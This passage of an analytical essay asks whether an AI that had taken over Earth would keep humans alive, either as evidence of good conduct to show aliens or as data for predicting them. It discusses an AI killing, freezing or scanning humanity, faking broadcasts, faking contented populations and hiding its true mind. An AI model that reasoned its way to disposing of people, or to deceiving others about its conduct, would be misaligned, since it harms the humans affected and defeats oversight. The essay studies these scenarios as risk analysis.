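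The signals that carry furthest also contain the least information. A radar pulse, for example, doesn't describe the people who sent it. Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, analysed Cosmic Call 1, a deliberate message that a 70-metre dish in Crimea beamed at several nearby stars in 1999. A receiver on the scale of the Square Kilometre Array could read the slowest version of the message from at most 19 light years away, and the closest target was 32 light years away. By adding up the signal over four hours, the same receiver could detect the transmission from 648 light years away, but this would blur the individual bits and destroy the message. Distant aliens might therefore learn that somebody near the Sun had a transmitter without learning what kind of being built it.

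Old signals from Earth would rule out some lies. The AI couldn't claim that its creators lived around another star, for example, and aliens close enough to have watched television would know what humans looked like. But these signals would show only that humans had existed. Once the AI controlled the transmitters, new broadcasts would no longer be independent evidence, because it could keep sending invented television indefinitely. Silence wouldn't prove that humans had died out either, since a living civilization might switch to quieter technology.

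The 2023 letter suggests that aliens might use these old broadcasts to tell surviving humans from ones the AI had re-created. That seems too hopeful, because an AI could make new humans who matched the broadcasts. The letter also suggests that aliens are watching Earth now, in which case they could tell the difference without the broadcasts.

### Asking for help in advance

Miller and avturchin propose that humans use the head start that radio gives to ask aliens to favour any AI that had treated its creators well. Humans would promise to do the same for AIs that the aliens built. The message would also tell recipients not to run or build anything described in a transmission from Earth until they had verified that no hostile AI controlled the planet. Turchin's *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* warned that the search for extraterrestrial intelligence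 (SETI) might pick up a transmission describing an AI designed to copy itself. Miller and avturchin worry about the reverse case, in which an AI from Earth sends such a transmission and takes over the civilization that receives it. An AI could spread this way at the speed of light, faster than any ship.

The broadcast might influence the AI even if no alien ever heard it. The AI would know that humans had sent it and that aliens might be applying the rule. If the recipients were in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, the AI would have to wait about five million years for a reply. Miller and avturchin add that the message would probably end up in the AI's training data and might lead it to take aliens more seriously.

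They would aim at distant aliens first, because distance gives the recipients more warning. If a message and a ship leave Earth together, and the ship travels at a fraction $v$ of the speed of light, then at a distance of $D$ light years the message arrives ahead of the ship by

$$D\left(\frac{1}{v} - 1\right) \text{ years.}$$

For Andromeda and a ship at 90 per cent of light speed, the warning comes to about 278,000 years, so the figure of 280,000 given in the discussion of the proposal is right. A faster ship would give much less warning, about 25,000 years at 99 per cent of light speed and 2,500 at 99.9 per cent. Aliens 50 light years away would get less than six years' warning of a ship at 90 per cent.

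One commenter pointed out that 280,000 years is about one round trip across Andromeda at light speed, which leaves its inhabitants little time to organize a common defence. A defender of the proposal answered that the message would reach many places at nearly the same time, and each could start preparing without waiting for the others.

Another commenter asked whether anyone had calculated the power required, and whether the aliens would need an antenna the size of a solar system. Nobody in the thread did the calculation, but it is easy with Billingham and Benford's formula. To read 100 bits per second from the Crimean dish, aliens in Andromeda would need a receiving dish about 50,000 kilometres across, roughly four times the width of the Earth. If the transmitter were as strong as the radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, the most powerful ever built, they would need a dish about 11,000 kilometres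 across. An old civilization could perhaps build one, as the proposal's defenders assumed, but it would also have to point the dish almost exactly at the Sun while the message was arriving, and it's not clear why it would.

Sending a message to closer aliens is easier but not cheap. Billingham and Benford estimate that a beacon that could reach 1,000 light years would cost $1.2 billion if it sent short pulses and $6.8 billion if it transmitted continuously. Miller and avturchin hoped to borrow existing transmitters during quiet periods.

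The aliens would then have to understand the message. Billingham and Benford note that the aliens would need to guess the bit rate and which of many encoding methods the sender had used. Miller and avturchin mention CosmicOS, an artificial language that is supposed to make sense to anyone who knows physics and computing. A commenter asked whether physicists who had never seen it could decipher it. The defender knew of no such test, but said that human hackers had broken much harder codes. The commenter was unconvinced because codebreakers know there is a meaningful text underneath. An English speaker who had never seen a writing system like Chinese, the commenter argued, might find plain Chinese harder to decipher than encrypted English. Simple pictures, sent line by line like an old television signal, might be a better start.

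Another objection was that a civilization may spend only a couple of centuries able to receive radio before it thinks about dangerous AI, so hardly any recipients would benefit from the warning. The reply was that the message also asks for help, which an older civilization could give. This is a good reply for the rule about creators, because an AI would care most about the opinion of old and powerful aliens.

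The broadcast might also attract hostile aliens. Billingham and Benford want a moratorium on deliberate messages until there has been an international debate about the risk. Miller and avturchin reply that Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, so any aliens able to attack probably know about it already, and that humans will almost certainly have a superintelligence to defend them by the time an attack could arrive. But aliens might ignore a planet of microbes and ferns for a very long time and still worry about one with radio transmitters. The reply also assumes that the superintelligence would be willing to defend humans, although the proposal is based on doubt that it would be.

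Even if everything went well, the broadcast would give the aliens a rule without the facts they needed to apply it. It might also make those facts harder to get. Exposing the AI as possibly hostile would force it to work harder at seeming friendly, which was one argument for the broadcast but is also a reason to expect better fakes. Aliens who took the warning seriously would distrust everything from Earth, including a truthful broadcast from living humans. Miller and avturchin accept a version of this problem: the warning would hurt humanity's credibility if people later built a trustworthy AI.

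### Reading each other's minds

Aliens might not need evidence about how the AI treated humans. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect each other's minds to check whether they are honest. If their minds were too hard to read, they could redesign themselves to be easier to understand, or jointly oversee the construction of a third AI that both trusted to represent their interests. This would address the aliens' main concern, whether the AI will cheat them. It could also expose an AI that was waiting to betray them, which would look just as generous toward humans as an honest one.

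An AI that has just met aliens would have good reason not to let them inspect its mind, because it would be exposing its weak points without knowing which side is stronger. The aliens could also display an honest-looking mind while hiding their real aims. But the AI could show them living humans without making itself vulnerable.

But these worries do little to restore the case for keeping humans alive. If a party can fake its own mind well enough to fool a superintelligence, it can surely fake a planet of contented people. Building an AI jointly would also avoid some of the danger, because each side would examine the new mind and could keep most of its own private. This works best between equals. Yudkowsky and Soares say humans could not join such a deal because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them, and a weak AI dealing with a much stronger one might have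 the same problem.

Inspecting a mind may also be impossible at a distance, because an AI could transmit a copy of an honest mind and run a different one on its ships. So in some encounters, neither side may be able to verify the other's mind. Humans would help in those cases only if the aliens could still verify that the humans were real and doing well. There seem to be few situations in which aliens could check the humans but not the AI's mind, although a long visit to a planet whose inhabitants could talk freely might be one.

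### A game with visible strategies

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) models what could happen if each side could see how the other makes decisions. The paper opens with two species of very unequal power meeting in space, where the stronger can study the weaker closely before deciding how to treat it. In each round, one player, called the dictator, either splits a sum equally with a recipient or takes all of it, and the recipient has no say. Every player has a written strategy, which the dictator can read before choosing, and a language model works out what the dictator's strategy implies.

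Glass ran nine strategies against each other, with every player acting as both dictator and recipient. The dictator had 60 to divide, and a player who received $v$ got a benefit of $\ln(1+v)$, so extra resources mattered less to those who already had a lot. Sharing equally therefore reduced the dictator's benefit by $\ln 61 - \ln 31$, or about 0.68, and increased the recipient's by $\ln 31$, or about 3.43. A player who shared five times and received a share once still came out slightly ahead.

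Under these conditions, always taking came last and always sharing came second to last. The winner was Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it. Two other language models, given the same documents, matched more than 96 per cent of the decisions. Mirror's success was partly luck, however. When two players with this rule meet, it is equally consistent for both to share or for both to take. The language model chose sharing because that seemed to be what the strategy's author intended, but aliens would have no referee to make that choice.

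Chivalry, the third-place strategy, treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. This is fairly close to judging an AI by how it treats the harmless. But the runner-up, Cooperation Coalition, is designed to take from players who always share. The rationale is that their generosity sustains exploiters. Chivalry was the only strategy that punished the coalition for this. The strategy of always taking also took from the coalition, but it did that to everyone. Mirror kept sharing with the coalition because the coalition shared with Mirror.

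Glass also calculated which strategies would dominate if successful ones spread. Under strong selection, about 80 per cent of 2,000 random starting mixtures led to a population in which Chivalry and the players who always share had nearly vanished. In the rest, both survived. Players who can read each other's strategies can thus cooperate very well without caring how any of them treats a third party, which weakens the case that aliens would hold human deaths against the AI.

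Humans are also in a worse position than any player in the game. Every player gets a turn as dictator, and Glass notes that a player's standing depends on having some potential to become dictator. Humans would have little or none once a superintelligence was in charge. Glass also assumes that strategies are visible with certainty, and acknowledges that misrepresentation would change how the game works. If aliens could see an AI's strategy, they could check how it would treat them without looking at what happened to its creators.

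The cooperative result also depends on diminishing returns. A paperclip maximizer has none, so a dictator who shares loses exactly as much as the recipient gains, and cooperation creates no surplus. In that case, Glass's population divides evenly among Mirror, Cooperation Coalition, Chivalry and the strategy of always taking.

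## Humans as a model of how other evolved species think

An expanding AI might keep humans alive to help it predict what aliens will do. This modelling argument doesn't depend on what aliens can verify or whether they care about creators. In 2010, a LessWrong commenter argued that few superintelligent agents would destroy humanity, even if their programmers took no special care over safety, because humans are part of the evidence about what aliens might be like. An immediate objection was that a superintelligence could model aliens well without any living humans. But humans use very little of the solar system's resources, so the AI might keep them if it saw even a tiny chance that they would reveal something its best model missed. However, killing humanity early on might slightly improve the AI's chance of not being stopped, and that benefit might be slightly larger.

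The argument appeared again in 2012, in the discussion under *Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments*. A commenter claimed that a broad range of superintelligences would preserve their history, simulate it, and study their origins intensely to learn what forms aliens might take. The commenter said that even an AI that cared only about gold atoms would do this, but did not claim it for every superintelligence, or even for 99 per cent of those people are likely to build.

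Such an AI would plausibly think hard about aliens, because once it controls everything nearby, they are one of the few things left that could destroy it. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, treats other superintelligences as something an advanced AI would naturally consider, for example when trying to explain the Fermi paradox. It is less clear how much the AI could learn about aliens from humans.

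### What one species can show

The existence of humans proves that at least one kind of technological species is possible. It provides almost no evidence about how often such species arise, because any AI built by one will find that its own planet produced one, however rare they are elsewhere.

Nor do eight billion people amount to eight billion examples of an evolved intelligence. Suppose the AI wants to predict how readily a species attacks strangers, and can score this on a scale. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance between the averages of different species, and $\sigma^2$ the variance between individuals within a species. If the AI starts with no idea of the average across all species and has studied $n$ humans, the expected squared error of its prediction for a new species is

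$$2\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

One $\tau^2$ is there because humans may be an unusual species, and the other because the aliens may be. If both variances are 1, the error is 3 after the AI has studied one person, 2.1 after ten people and 2.001 after a thousand. Studying more people can never bring it below 2, but studying a second species that had evolved independently would lower that limit to 1.5.

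The commenter who made the argument in 2012 accepted that human history would matter less once the AI had met advanced aliens, but said that primitive aliens would still be very interesting.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the AI can only take averages. Physicists can predict how hydrogen behaves without sampling it from many galaxies, because they understand why it behaves that way. If an AI could work out why humans resent cheats, it could predict which other species would too by checking whether the same causes were at work. This helps only with traits with general causes.

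### Traits that might recur

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently develop similar traits, gives some idea of which traits other evolved species might share with humans. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes that focus an image through a lens, although their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most simple organs for sensing light. New Caledonian crows and chimpanzees both make tools.

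Biologists disagree about how repeatable evolution is. Stephen Jay Gould thought that if the history of life could start again, it would come out differently each time and almost certainly without humans. Simon Conway Morris thinks evolution arrives at the same solutions so often that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable.

An experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 gives some support to both sides. He started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor and kept them in the same conditions. All twelve evolved faster growth and bigger cells. After more than 30,000 generations, one population also evolved a way to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in every flask from the beginning. Someone who had seen only that population could not have told that its growth rate was typical and its ability to feed on citrate was rare. An AI that knows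 only humans would have much the same trouble telling which human traits are typical of evolved species.

The AI can improve its guesses about aliens a little by looking at other animals as well as humans. The traits most likely to recur are those that solve a problem nearly every evolved species has. Animals that didn't try to stay alive left few descendants, so aliens probably try to stay alive. Favouring relatives is common on Earth for similar reasons, and some animals return favours: vampire bats share blood with roost-mates that have fed them before. Counting in tens is less likely to recur, because it presumably depends on having ten fingers.

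It is harder to tell whether war evolves independently in different species. Chimpanzees raid neighbouring groups, but they are so closely related to humans that they hardly count as a separate case. Many ants, which are a separate case, fight wars between colonies, but they are a poor guide to diplomacy. The AI would like to know whether a technological species descended from solitary hunters would go to war as readily as humans do, but Earth has no such species. The evidence from convergence is strongest for simple traits and weakest for those that would matter in an encounter with aliens. It also comes mostly from other animals, so it is as much a reason to study the rest of the biosphere as to study people.

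Aliens may also have changed a great deal since they evolved. According to an article in Scientific American, life around a star older than the sun could have had a head start of a billion years or more, ample time for a species to redesign itself or hand control to machines. Evolution might still explain what the original species wanted, and a loyal AI would presumably want something similar. But if the species lost control of its AI, the species' psychology may be a poor guide to what the AI wants. For example, if an AI from Earth wanted to make paperclips, aliens would not guess this from studying humans, even in great detail.

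Turchin suggests that an AI that evolves might converge on values like human ones, because evolution produced those too. If so, humans would be a better guide to alien machines. But an AI that is indifferent to humans has decent evidence against this convergence, because its own goals are not like human ones.

### When a better forecast is worth having

Even good evidence about aliens is useless to an AI that would do the same thing without it. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do if it sees the evidence before it chooses. If $a$ is an action, $u$ is how well things turn out and $s$ is the result of a study, the value of the study is

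$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u \mid a, s]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u \mid a].$$

Leaving aside the resources the study uses, its expected value to the AI can't be negative, because the AI can ignore the result. The value is zero if no result would change the AI's choice.

Suppose the AI is about to expand into a region where it expects to find aliens. Fortifying the border would take 10 units of resources and prevent any further loss. If the AI leaves the border open and the aliens are hostile, it loses 100 units. It should therefore fortify if it thinks the chance of hostility is more than 10 per cent. It currently puts the chance at 5 per cent, so it would leave the border open and lose 5 units on average.

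Suppose the AI can study humans first. There is a one-in-four chance that the study will raise its estimate of hostility to 17 per cent, and a three-in-four chance that the estimate will fall to 1 per cent. The AI would fortify after the higher estimate and leave the border open after the lower one, for an average loss of 3.25 units. The study is worth 1.75 units, and even a perfect forecast would be worth only 4.5.

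If the study could only move the estimate to 8 or 4 per cent, the AI would leave the border open either way, so what it learned about aliens would be worth nothing.

The study can also become worthless if the aliens are more dangerous. If an attack would take 1,000 units instead of 100, the AI should fortify whenever the chance of hostility is above 1 per cent. It would then fortify with or without the study, because even the reassuring result would leave the chance above that level. Proponents of the modelling argument stress that aliens could be a mortal threat, but an AI that took the threat seriously enough would arm itself whatever it learned from humans.

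Besides deciding whether to fortify a border, the AI would have to choose what to offer the aliens and which of their threats to believe, and humans might be more useful for those decisions. Turchin argues more generally that an AI can't know which information will turn out to be critical, so it should preserve all of it, including the Earth. The AI should allow for decisions it hasn't foreseen, but every asteroid contains unique information too, and an AI that left everything intact for this reason would never build anything.

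An AI that could watch aliens through telescopes for a few thousand years would probably learn much more about them than it could from studying humans. Its knowledge of humans matters most for choices it has to make before it has seen any aliens, such as how well to arm probes that will travel for millions of years.

### How long people would stay useful

Much of the 2012 discussion was about how much studying the AI would do. One commenter agreed that the AI would want to predict hostile aliens, but thought this would take only a tiny portion of an interstellar civilization's resources. As the AI put more resources into modelling aliens, each additional unit would yield fewer insights, and even fewer that it could act on. This alone would not doom humans, since a tiny portion of a galaxy's resources is plenty for them.

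A more serious objection was that one generation of humans would provide more than enough data, and a generation is a very short time for an AI that may last for billions of years. The argument's defender answered that humans might stay useful for billions of years as well, because they reveal so much about what aliens are like that the AI could hardly finish learning from them. A critic replied that, even then, the AI would have reason to keep humans only if that were the best use of its resources.

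The critic is right about the standard, but humans need so few resources that they might meet it even if they had very little to offer. That might be the case, since increasing the population from one billion to two billion lowers the error in the earlier formula by only half a billionth.

Later generations could show the AI some things that one generation couldn't, such as how a society behaves after ten thousand years of peace. But these people would be living under a superintelligence, so after a while the AI would mostly be studying the effects of its own rule. The AI could avoid this by hiding from them. One commenter imagined people living as in *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that his home town is a television set. The commenter also warned that an AI with a scientific interest in the past might give people the short, poor lives that most people in history have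 had.

Another critic asked why human history would be a better guide to aliens than several alternatives, each with some advantage.

| Evidence the AI could use instead | Advantage over human history | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AIs and their history | They exist anyway, and could vary more than humans do | All of them descend from human engineering |
| Other living things | They show how evolution works equally well | None of them has built a technological civilization |
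| New life forms that the AI designs | The AI can test a hypothesis directly | They may share the AI's mistaken assumptions |
| Humans that the AI simulates or raises | The AI can try many scenarios and intervene in them | They are still only one species |

The defender conceded some points here. An AI that studied only other animals would miss some of the most interesting parts of its own origin, but it would probably preserve a large part of the ecosystem along with humans. The defender also mostly had no objection to experiments that created living humans. That is consistent, since an AI that raises people for research has at least kept the species from dying out, but it abandons the claim that the AI needs the people who are alive when it takes over.

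Another commenter argued that a powerful AI would simulate human minds as part of its thinking, because detailed simulation is the best way to make predictions. A critic pointed out that this doesn't show a need for living people unless simulated people count as living. Either way, an AI that got all its predictions from simulations would have no use for human bodies.

### Simulating the neighbours

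Human history happened only once, which makes it hard to tell what caused what. *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* explains that with a simulation that obeyed the laws of nature, researchers could separate causes from correlations by changing the starting conditions and seeing what would have happened. An AI could, for instance, simulate two species that differed only in whether parents raise their young or abandon them as eggs, and see which was better at keeping treaties with strangers.

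The Center on Long-Term Risk is a research group concerned with preventing extreme suffering in the future. Its report *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* describes expanding civilizations that simulate many species at roughly the human stage of development. They might do this to learn the values or behaviour of other expanding civilizations they could encounter. The report calls these "historical simulations", although most of the history would belong to other planets. They differ from ancestor simulations, which recreate only a civilization's own past.

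The AI should have enough computing power to simulate human minds. The report cites Bostrom's estimate that a civilization could run $10^{29}$ human lives per second with the resources of the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way. About $10^{11}$ humans have ever lived, and the report assumes that no more than $10^{12}$ will have lived by the time humanity's successors start to expand. Simulating that many lives would take $10^{-17}$ of the civilization's resources for one second. But simulating the billions of years of evolution that produced human minds could take vastly more, unless the AI found shortcuts.

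The report considers civilizations that devote a fixed amount of resources to simulations and others that devote a fixed share of their resources. If the 2012 commenter was right about diminishing returns, an AI that only wants to predict its neighbours seems more likely to devote a fixed amount, because it would stop when further simulations no longer affected its plans.

Jaan Tallinn, the programmer who helped launch Skype, described a related idea in his talk *Why Now?* (2012). He imagined superintelligences that want to find each other, but travel wastes energy and they think so fast that light seems very slow to them. Instead of searching, they could simulate one another's origins. But some of them are so far apart that light can never pass between them, so simulating those would not prepare an AI for a real encounter.

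In its definition of historical simulations, the Center on Long-Term Risk assumes that each kind of species is as common in the simulations as it is in reality. The assumption is convenient for working out how simulated observers would affect estimates of how common aliens are. But an AI trying to predict its neighbours can't rely on it, because how common each kind of species is is what the AI is trying to find out. It could easily generate a million plausible species and still not know which of them it was likely to meet.

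### Checking the simulations against people

The AI would therefore need something real to check its simulations against. Climate scientists test their models by checking whether they reproduce past climates, and an AI could do something similar with humans. It could start a simulation with early primates, see how often anything like humanity emerged, and compare the result with what people did. Humans are the only technological species it could use for this, so simulations would make accurate data about them more valuable.

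The trouble is that a single species is a weak test. The AI could adjust its simulator until it produced perfect humans and still be badly wrong about everyone else. Humans would let it reject simulators that got humans wrong, but wouldn't help it choose among the ones that got them right. Aliens with simulators of their own would have the same problem, which might be one reason for them to buy a copy of Earth's records, as they do in a scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*

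Living people would be better than any record for some tests of the AI's simulator. If the AI built the simulator from everything it knew about human history, reproducing that history would prove little. A fairer test would be to predict how people will behave in a situation nobody has faced, then put some people in it and watch. Old data can't provide the results of such a test, so this is a better reason to keep humans alive than the idea that they are inexhaustible.

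It is also a reason that gets weaker with use. By a standard rule of thumb, Laplace's rule of succession, if a simulator has passed $m$ tests in a row, the chance that it fails the next one is about

$$\frac{1}{m+2}.$$

The chance of a failure is about one in a thousand after a thousand successes, and about one in a million after a million. It never reaches zero, which is consistent with the tiny chance, raised in the 2010 exchange, that a model might miss something. But a failure would be useful only if it changed the AI's forecast of what aliens would do enough to affect a decision.

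Humans would thus be most useful for testing while the AI's simulator was still poor, which is probably also when the AI had most to fear from them. If the AI spared them through that period, it would already have its most valuable data by the time they were harmless.

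## Living people or stored records

An AI that wanted humans as evidence to show aliens, or as data about aliens, would not have to keep everyone alive. It could leave human civilization free or manage a small population. It could also freeze people and store them, or keep only data, such as brain scans, genomes, or just the books and recordings humans left behind.

Turchin estimates that a space habitat needs about 10 tons of material per person, or roughly 100 billion tons for all of humanity. That is one part in 60 billion of the Earth's mass. A small group would need a base of a few thousand tons at most. Several milligrams of advanced computing material could hold exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The table extends Turchin's estimates to the other options.

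| What the AI keeps | As evidence of its conduct | As data about evolved minds | Rough mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free civilization | Strong, if aliens can talk to people freely | New behaviour that the AI did not plan | 100 billion tons in habitats, far more if it leaves the Earth alone |
| A small managed population | Weak, since it may look like a zoo | New experiments on a few people | A few thousand tons |
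| People in suspended storage | Some restraint, but no witnesses until they wake | Whole brains, including details a scan might miss | 11 million tons for everyone's brains |
| Brain scans or genomes | Very little | Nearly everything from a good scan, much less from a genome | Under a ton for scans of everyone |
| A written history | Almost none, since the AI controls the archive | What people did and wrote | Milligrams |

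The figure for scans is based on 10 petabytes, a hundredth of an exabyte, per person. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a human brain has between 100 and 1,000 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons. Ten bytes is enough to record which neurons a synapse joins and roughly how strong it is, so 1,000 trillion synapses would take 10 petabytes. If the AI needed a thousand times as much detail, scans of everyone would still weigh less than a thousand tons.

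However, mass is a poor measure of what an AI gives up to keep people alive. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that the AI would mainly lose time, because it has to slow its industrial expansion while it moves people into shelters. Leaving the Earth habitable would take more of its resources than shelters, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads (brain scans that run as software) might take about a trillionth.

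But to scan everyone, an AI would first have to round them up. A defender of these estimates guessed that keeping people physically alive would take between one and a thousand times the resources of uploading them. Scanning a few thousand people or copying existing records would take very few resources, and neither would delay the AI's expansion much.

### What a record leaves out

Suppose the AI trains a language model on somebody's diary. Zanichelli and colleagues use this example to distinguish a simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions. If it were asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, its answer would probably be made up, because the diary contains far less information than the writer's brain.

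A written history of humanity has the same weakness on a larger scale. It records what people did in situations they have faced, but an AI preparing to meet aliens wants to know what evolved minds do in new ones. An emulation would be much more useful. If it were accurate, the AI could also use it for the experiments that seemed to require living people.

Making an accurate emulation might require living people for a while. A map of a dead brain shows how its neurons connect, but nobody yet knows how to work out their behavior from the map alone. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is also unclear which biological details an emulation needs. An AI that killed everyone before solving these problems might find it had scanned the wrong things. This is a good reason for it to wait, but probably for years rather than millions of years.

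Yudkowsky and Soares similarly suggest, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, that an AI that cares about its own history might keep human brains "in amber", or a digital file of how people's atoms used to be arranged. They think an AI is unlikely to care about history at all, and even less likely to keep people alive and well for that reason. An AI that just liked interesting minds could build more interesting ones than ours.

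Their argument is even stronger against an AI that studies the past only to learn about aliens. Unlike a historian, who might feel that a living community has a value no archive can replace, an indifferent AI would keep whatever gave the best forecasts for the resources used. The argument is weaker against signalling, because aliens who want to know how the AI treats others are not asking for information about human brains.

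### Rebuilding people later

An encounter with aliens may be hundreds of millions of years away. An AI could store human data until then and make people if it ever needed them.

Keeping the data that long should be easy. The University of Southampton's *Human genome stored on ‘everlasting’ memory crystal* (2024) describes a glass-like disc that can hold up to 360 terabytes and should last for billions of years. At two bits for each of the three billion letters in a genome, about 17,000 discs would hold the genomes of everyone alive. In *Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium* (2013), De Vries, Schellenberg and colleagues tested another material at high temperatures and concluded that it would last well over a million years. An AI could also recopy the data periodically and correct any errors.

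The University of Southampton acknowledges that nobody can yet make a person from genetic data alone, but a superintelligence with millions of years to work on it probably could. People made from genomes would start as babies with no language or culture, and the AI would have to raise them. Detailed brain scans might let it restore adults with their memories.

Let $c$ be the cost of keeping a living population, $s$ the cost of storing the data, $r$ the cost of rebuilding people, and $p$ the chance of an encounter. The AI pays $c$ whether or not aliens ever appear. If it stores data instead, it expects to pay

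$$s + p\,r.$$

Suppose storing records of people takes almost no resources, rebuilding people takes as many as keeping them alive would have, and the chance of meeting aliens is one in a hundred. Storing records would then save the AI about 99 per cent of the resources needed to keep people alive, on average. The AI can also carry the records on every ship and rebuild people wherever it meets aliens, whereas a living population might be millions of light years away.

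The 2023 letter to a future superintelligence replies that killing people and bringing them back might take more resources than leaving them alone. It asks an AI determined to kill everyone to first make sure it can reverse the decision. This is sensible advice for a young AI, which may not be able to scan anyone properly, but it matters much less to an AI that already has good scans and expects its resources to keep growing.

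### How long frozen people would last

Suspended storage looks like a compromise, since it preserves the original people and takes few resources. Turchin advises any AI that thinks it has to kill humanity to freeze people's brains, or at least scan them, so that it can reconstruct the people if it finds a use for them.

Some animals survive a very long time in this state. *A novel nematode species from the Siberian permafrost shares adaptive mechanisms* reports that tiny worms revived after an estimated 46,000 years in frozen ground. *Optimal timing for frozen-thawed embryo transfer*, a review of fertility research, cites an experiment in which mouse embryos were unharmed by as much radiation as they would receive naturally in 2,000 years.

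Over much longer periods, radiation becomes a serious problem that freezing can't prevent. Human bodies contain radioactive potassium, which gives them a dose of nearly 0.2 millisieverts a year. Frozen cells can't repair the damage as living cells do. After about 25,000 years, the total would exceed 4 sieverts, a dose that kills roughly half of the people who receive it and aren't treated.

Bacterial spores are far tougher, but they have limits too. In *The Unresolved Paradox of Viable Microorganisms in Ancient Halite*, Renshaw and Liu (2026) report a calculation for spores trapped in salt crystals. If the spores did not repair any damage, the chance of finding a live one in a small pocket of brine would fall to about 1 in 25,000 after 17 to 109 million years, depending mostly on the brine's potassium content.

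A superintelligence might repair frozen people as it thawed them, or wake them periodically so that their bodies could repair some of the damage. But if it needed a scan to work out what a ruined brain used to be like, the information that made up the person would have been preserved mostly in the scan. The person who woke up would then be hard to distinguish from one the AI had rebuilt from data.

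### Whether aliens could tell survivors from copies

Rebuilding people would be riskier for the AI if aliens could tell them from survivors, as the 2023 letter suggests. Old broadcasts would not help aliens much in telling them apart, but genes might. Every child is born with dozens of new mutations, so a population that had lived without interruption for 100 million years would have changed enormously. That is more than ten times as long as humans and chimpanzees have been separate. People rebuilt from stored genomes would resemble people from the twenty-first century, which could make aliens suspicious.

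Biologists have tried a test of this kind on bacteria from ancient salt. In 2000, researchers reported reviving a bacterium from a crystal about 250 million years old. Its genes were nearly identical to those of a modern species from the Dead Sea, which suggests recent contamination, although the researchers had carefully sterilized the crystal. Renshaw and Liu conclude that no single explanation fits all the reports of such bacteria. If it is this hard to date an organism when nobody is trying to deceive anyone, aliens would have little chance of detecting a deception by a superintelligence that could write 100 million years of mutations into the genomes it used. An honest AI could also confuse the test by preventing mutations to keep people healthy.

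The letter makes a stronger case that aliens would trust the AI less if they did find out. Keeping people alive for 100 million years means giving something up long before the AI knows whether anyone will reward it, while rebuilding them when a ship appears shows only that the AI wants something from those aboard. The rebuilt people might also make poor ambassadors, since anyone restored from a scan might remember what the AI did. *Epistle to the Successor*, a reworked version of the letter, warns that resurrected humans would be less inclined to trust the AI.

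Aliens who simply want humans to exist might be satisfied with rebuilt ones. Those who care about the particular people the AI killed might not be, even if each copy had all of the original's memories. But an AI that expected aliens to accept rebuilt humans would have little reason to keep anyone alive in the meantime.

### How preserved people would live

If the AI did keep living people to study, it would probably not keep many, because each additional person would teach it less. It might also give them the short, poor lives that worried a commenter in 2012. A rejoinder to the 2023 letter shares its title, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, but argues the opposite side. It accepts that some of the letter's arguments are valid reasons to keep some humans, but denies that they justify keeping anywhere near as many as there are now.

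The lives could be worse than historically accurate ones. The AI most wants to know how aliens would act when a powerful stranger arrived, so its most informative experiments might involve invasions, broken treaties and threats of extermination. It would learn little about this from happy people in a peaceful habitat.

An AI that wanted people for display might instead be tempted to alter them so that they always seemed content, and it might not care how it did so. Redwood Research counts this as death if the AI rewires people's brains without their informed consent and they become extremely different people. Such people would also be poor research subjects, because they would no longer show how an evolved species thinks. An AI that wanted humans for research therefore has a reason to leave their minds alone, but no reason to make them happy.

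### Extinction or suffering

A commenter on the 2023 letter worried that such appeals trade a risk of extinction for a risk of terrible suffering, since few of the arguments give the AI a reason to keep people's lives worth living. The commenter wasn't confident that the letter would change either risk much.

Whether the trade is bad depends on how likely the lives are to be good and how much weight suffering deserves. If a miserable life is as bad as a happy one is good, and extinction counts as zero, preservation is better than extinction if more than half of the lives are happy. Someone who thinks misery matters nine times as much would prefer preservation only if more than nine in ten were happy.

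Living people and scans also differ in how much suffering they could involve. A thousand people kept in a laboratory for 100 million years would live a total of 100 billion years, about as many as today's population lives in twelve and a half years. That would be horrible, but the suffering would be limited. Scans could lead to far more, because an AI could run as many copies as it had computers for. Aliens who bought scans from it might also run them for their own purposes. A frozen person or an unused scan doesn't suffer, so the danger is in what someone might later do with it.

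One reply is that an AI trying to look generous would need people to flourish. Miller and avturchin hope that their proposed rule for aliens would give an AI a reason to provide "decent lives". Aliens who would give more for living people than for frozen ones would probably also care how those people lived. But this protects people only to the extent that the aliens can check how they lived, and only by the aliens' idea of a good life. If the aliens couldn't see what happened before they arrived, the AI could keep people in storage, or in misery, until the aliens were on their way.

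Under the modelling argument, the AI has no further use for living people once it has accurate emulations to study instead. The signalling argument gives it a reason to keep people alive and treat them well throughout the wait, if aliens can tell a long history of good treatment from one put on recently for show.

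## How soon expanding civilizations would meet

An AI that kept humans alive to impress or learn about aliens would have to keep doing so until it met some. The best-known estimate of how long that would take comes from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). It concerns "grabby" civilizations, which expand and prevent new civilizations from arising in the space they occupy. An AI that spread outward from Earth would be one of these. The estimate starts from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early in the universe's history.

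### Why humans seem early

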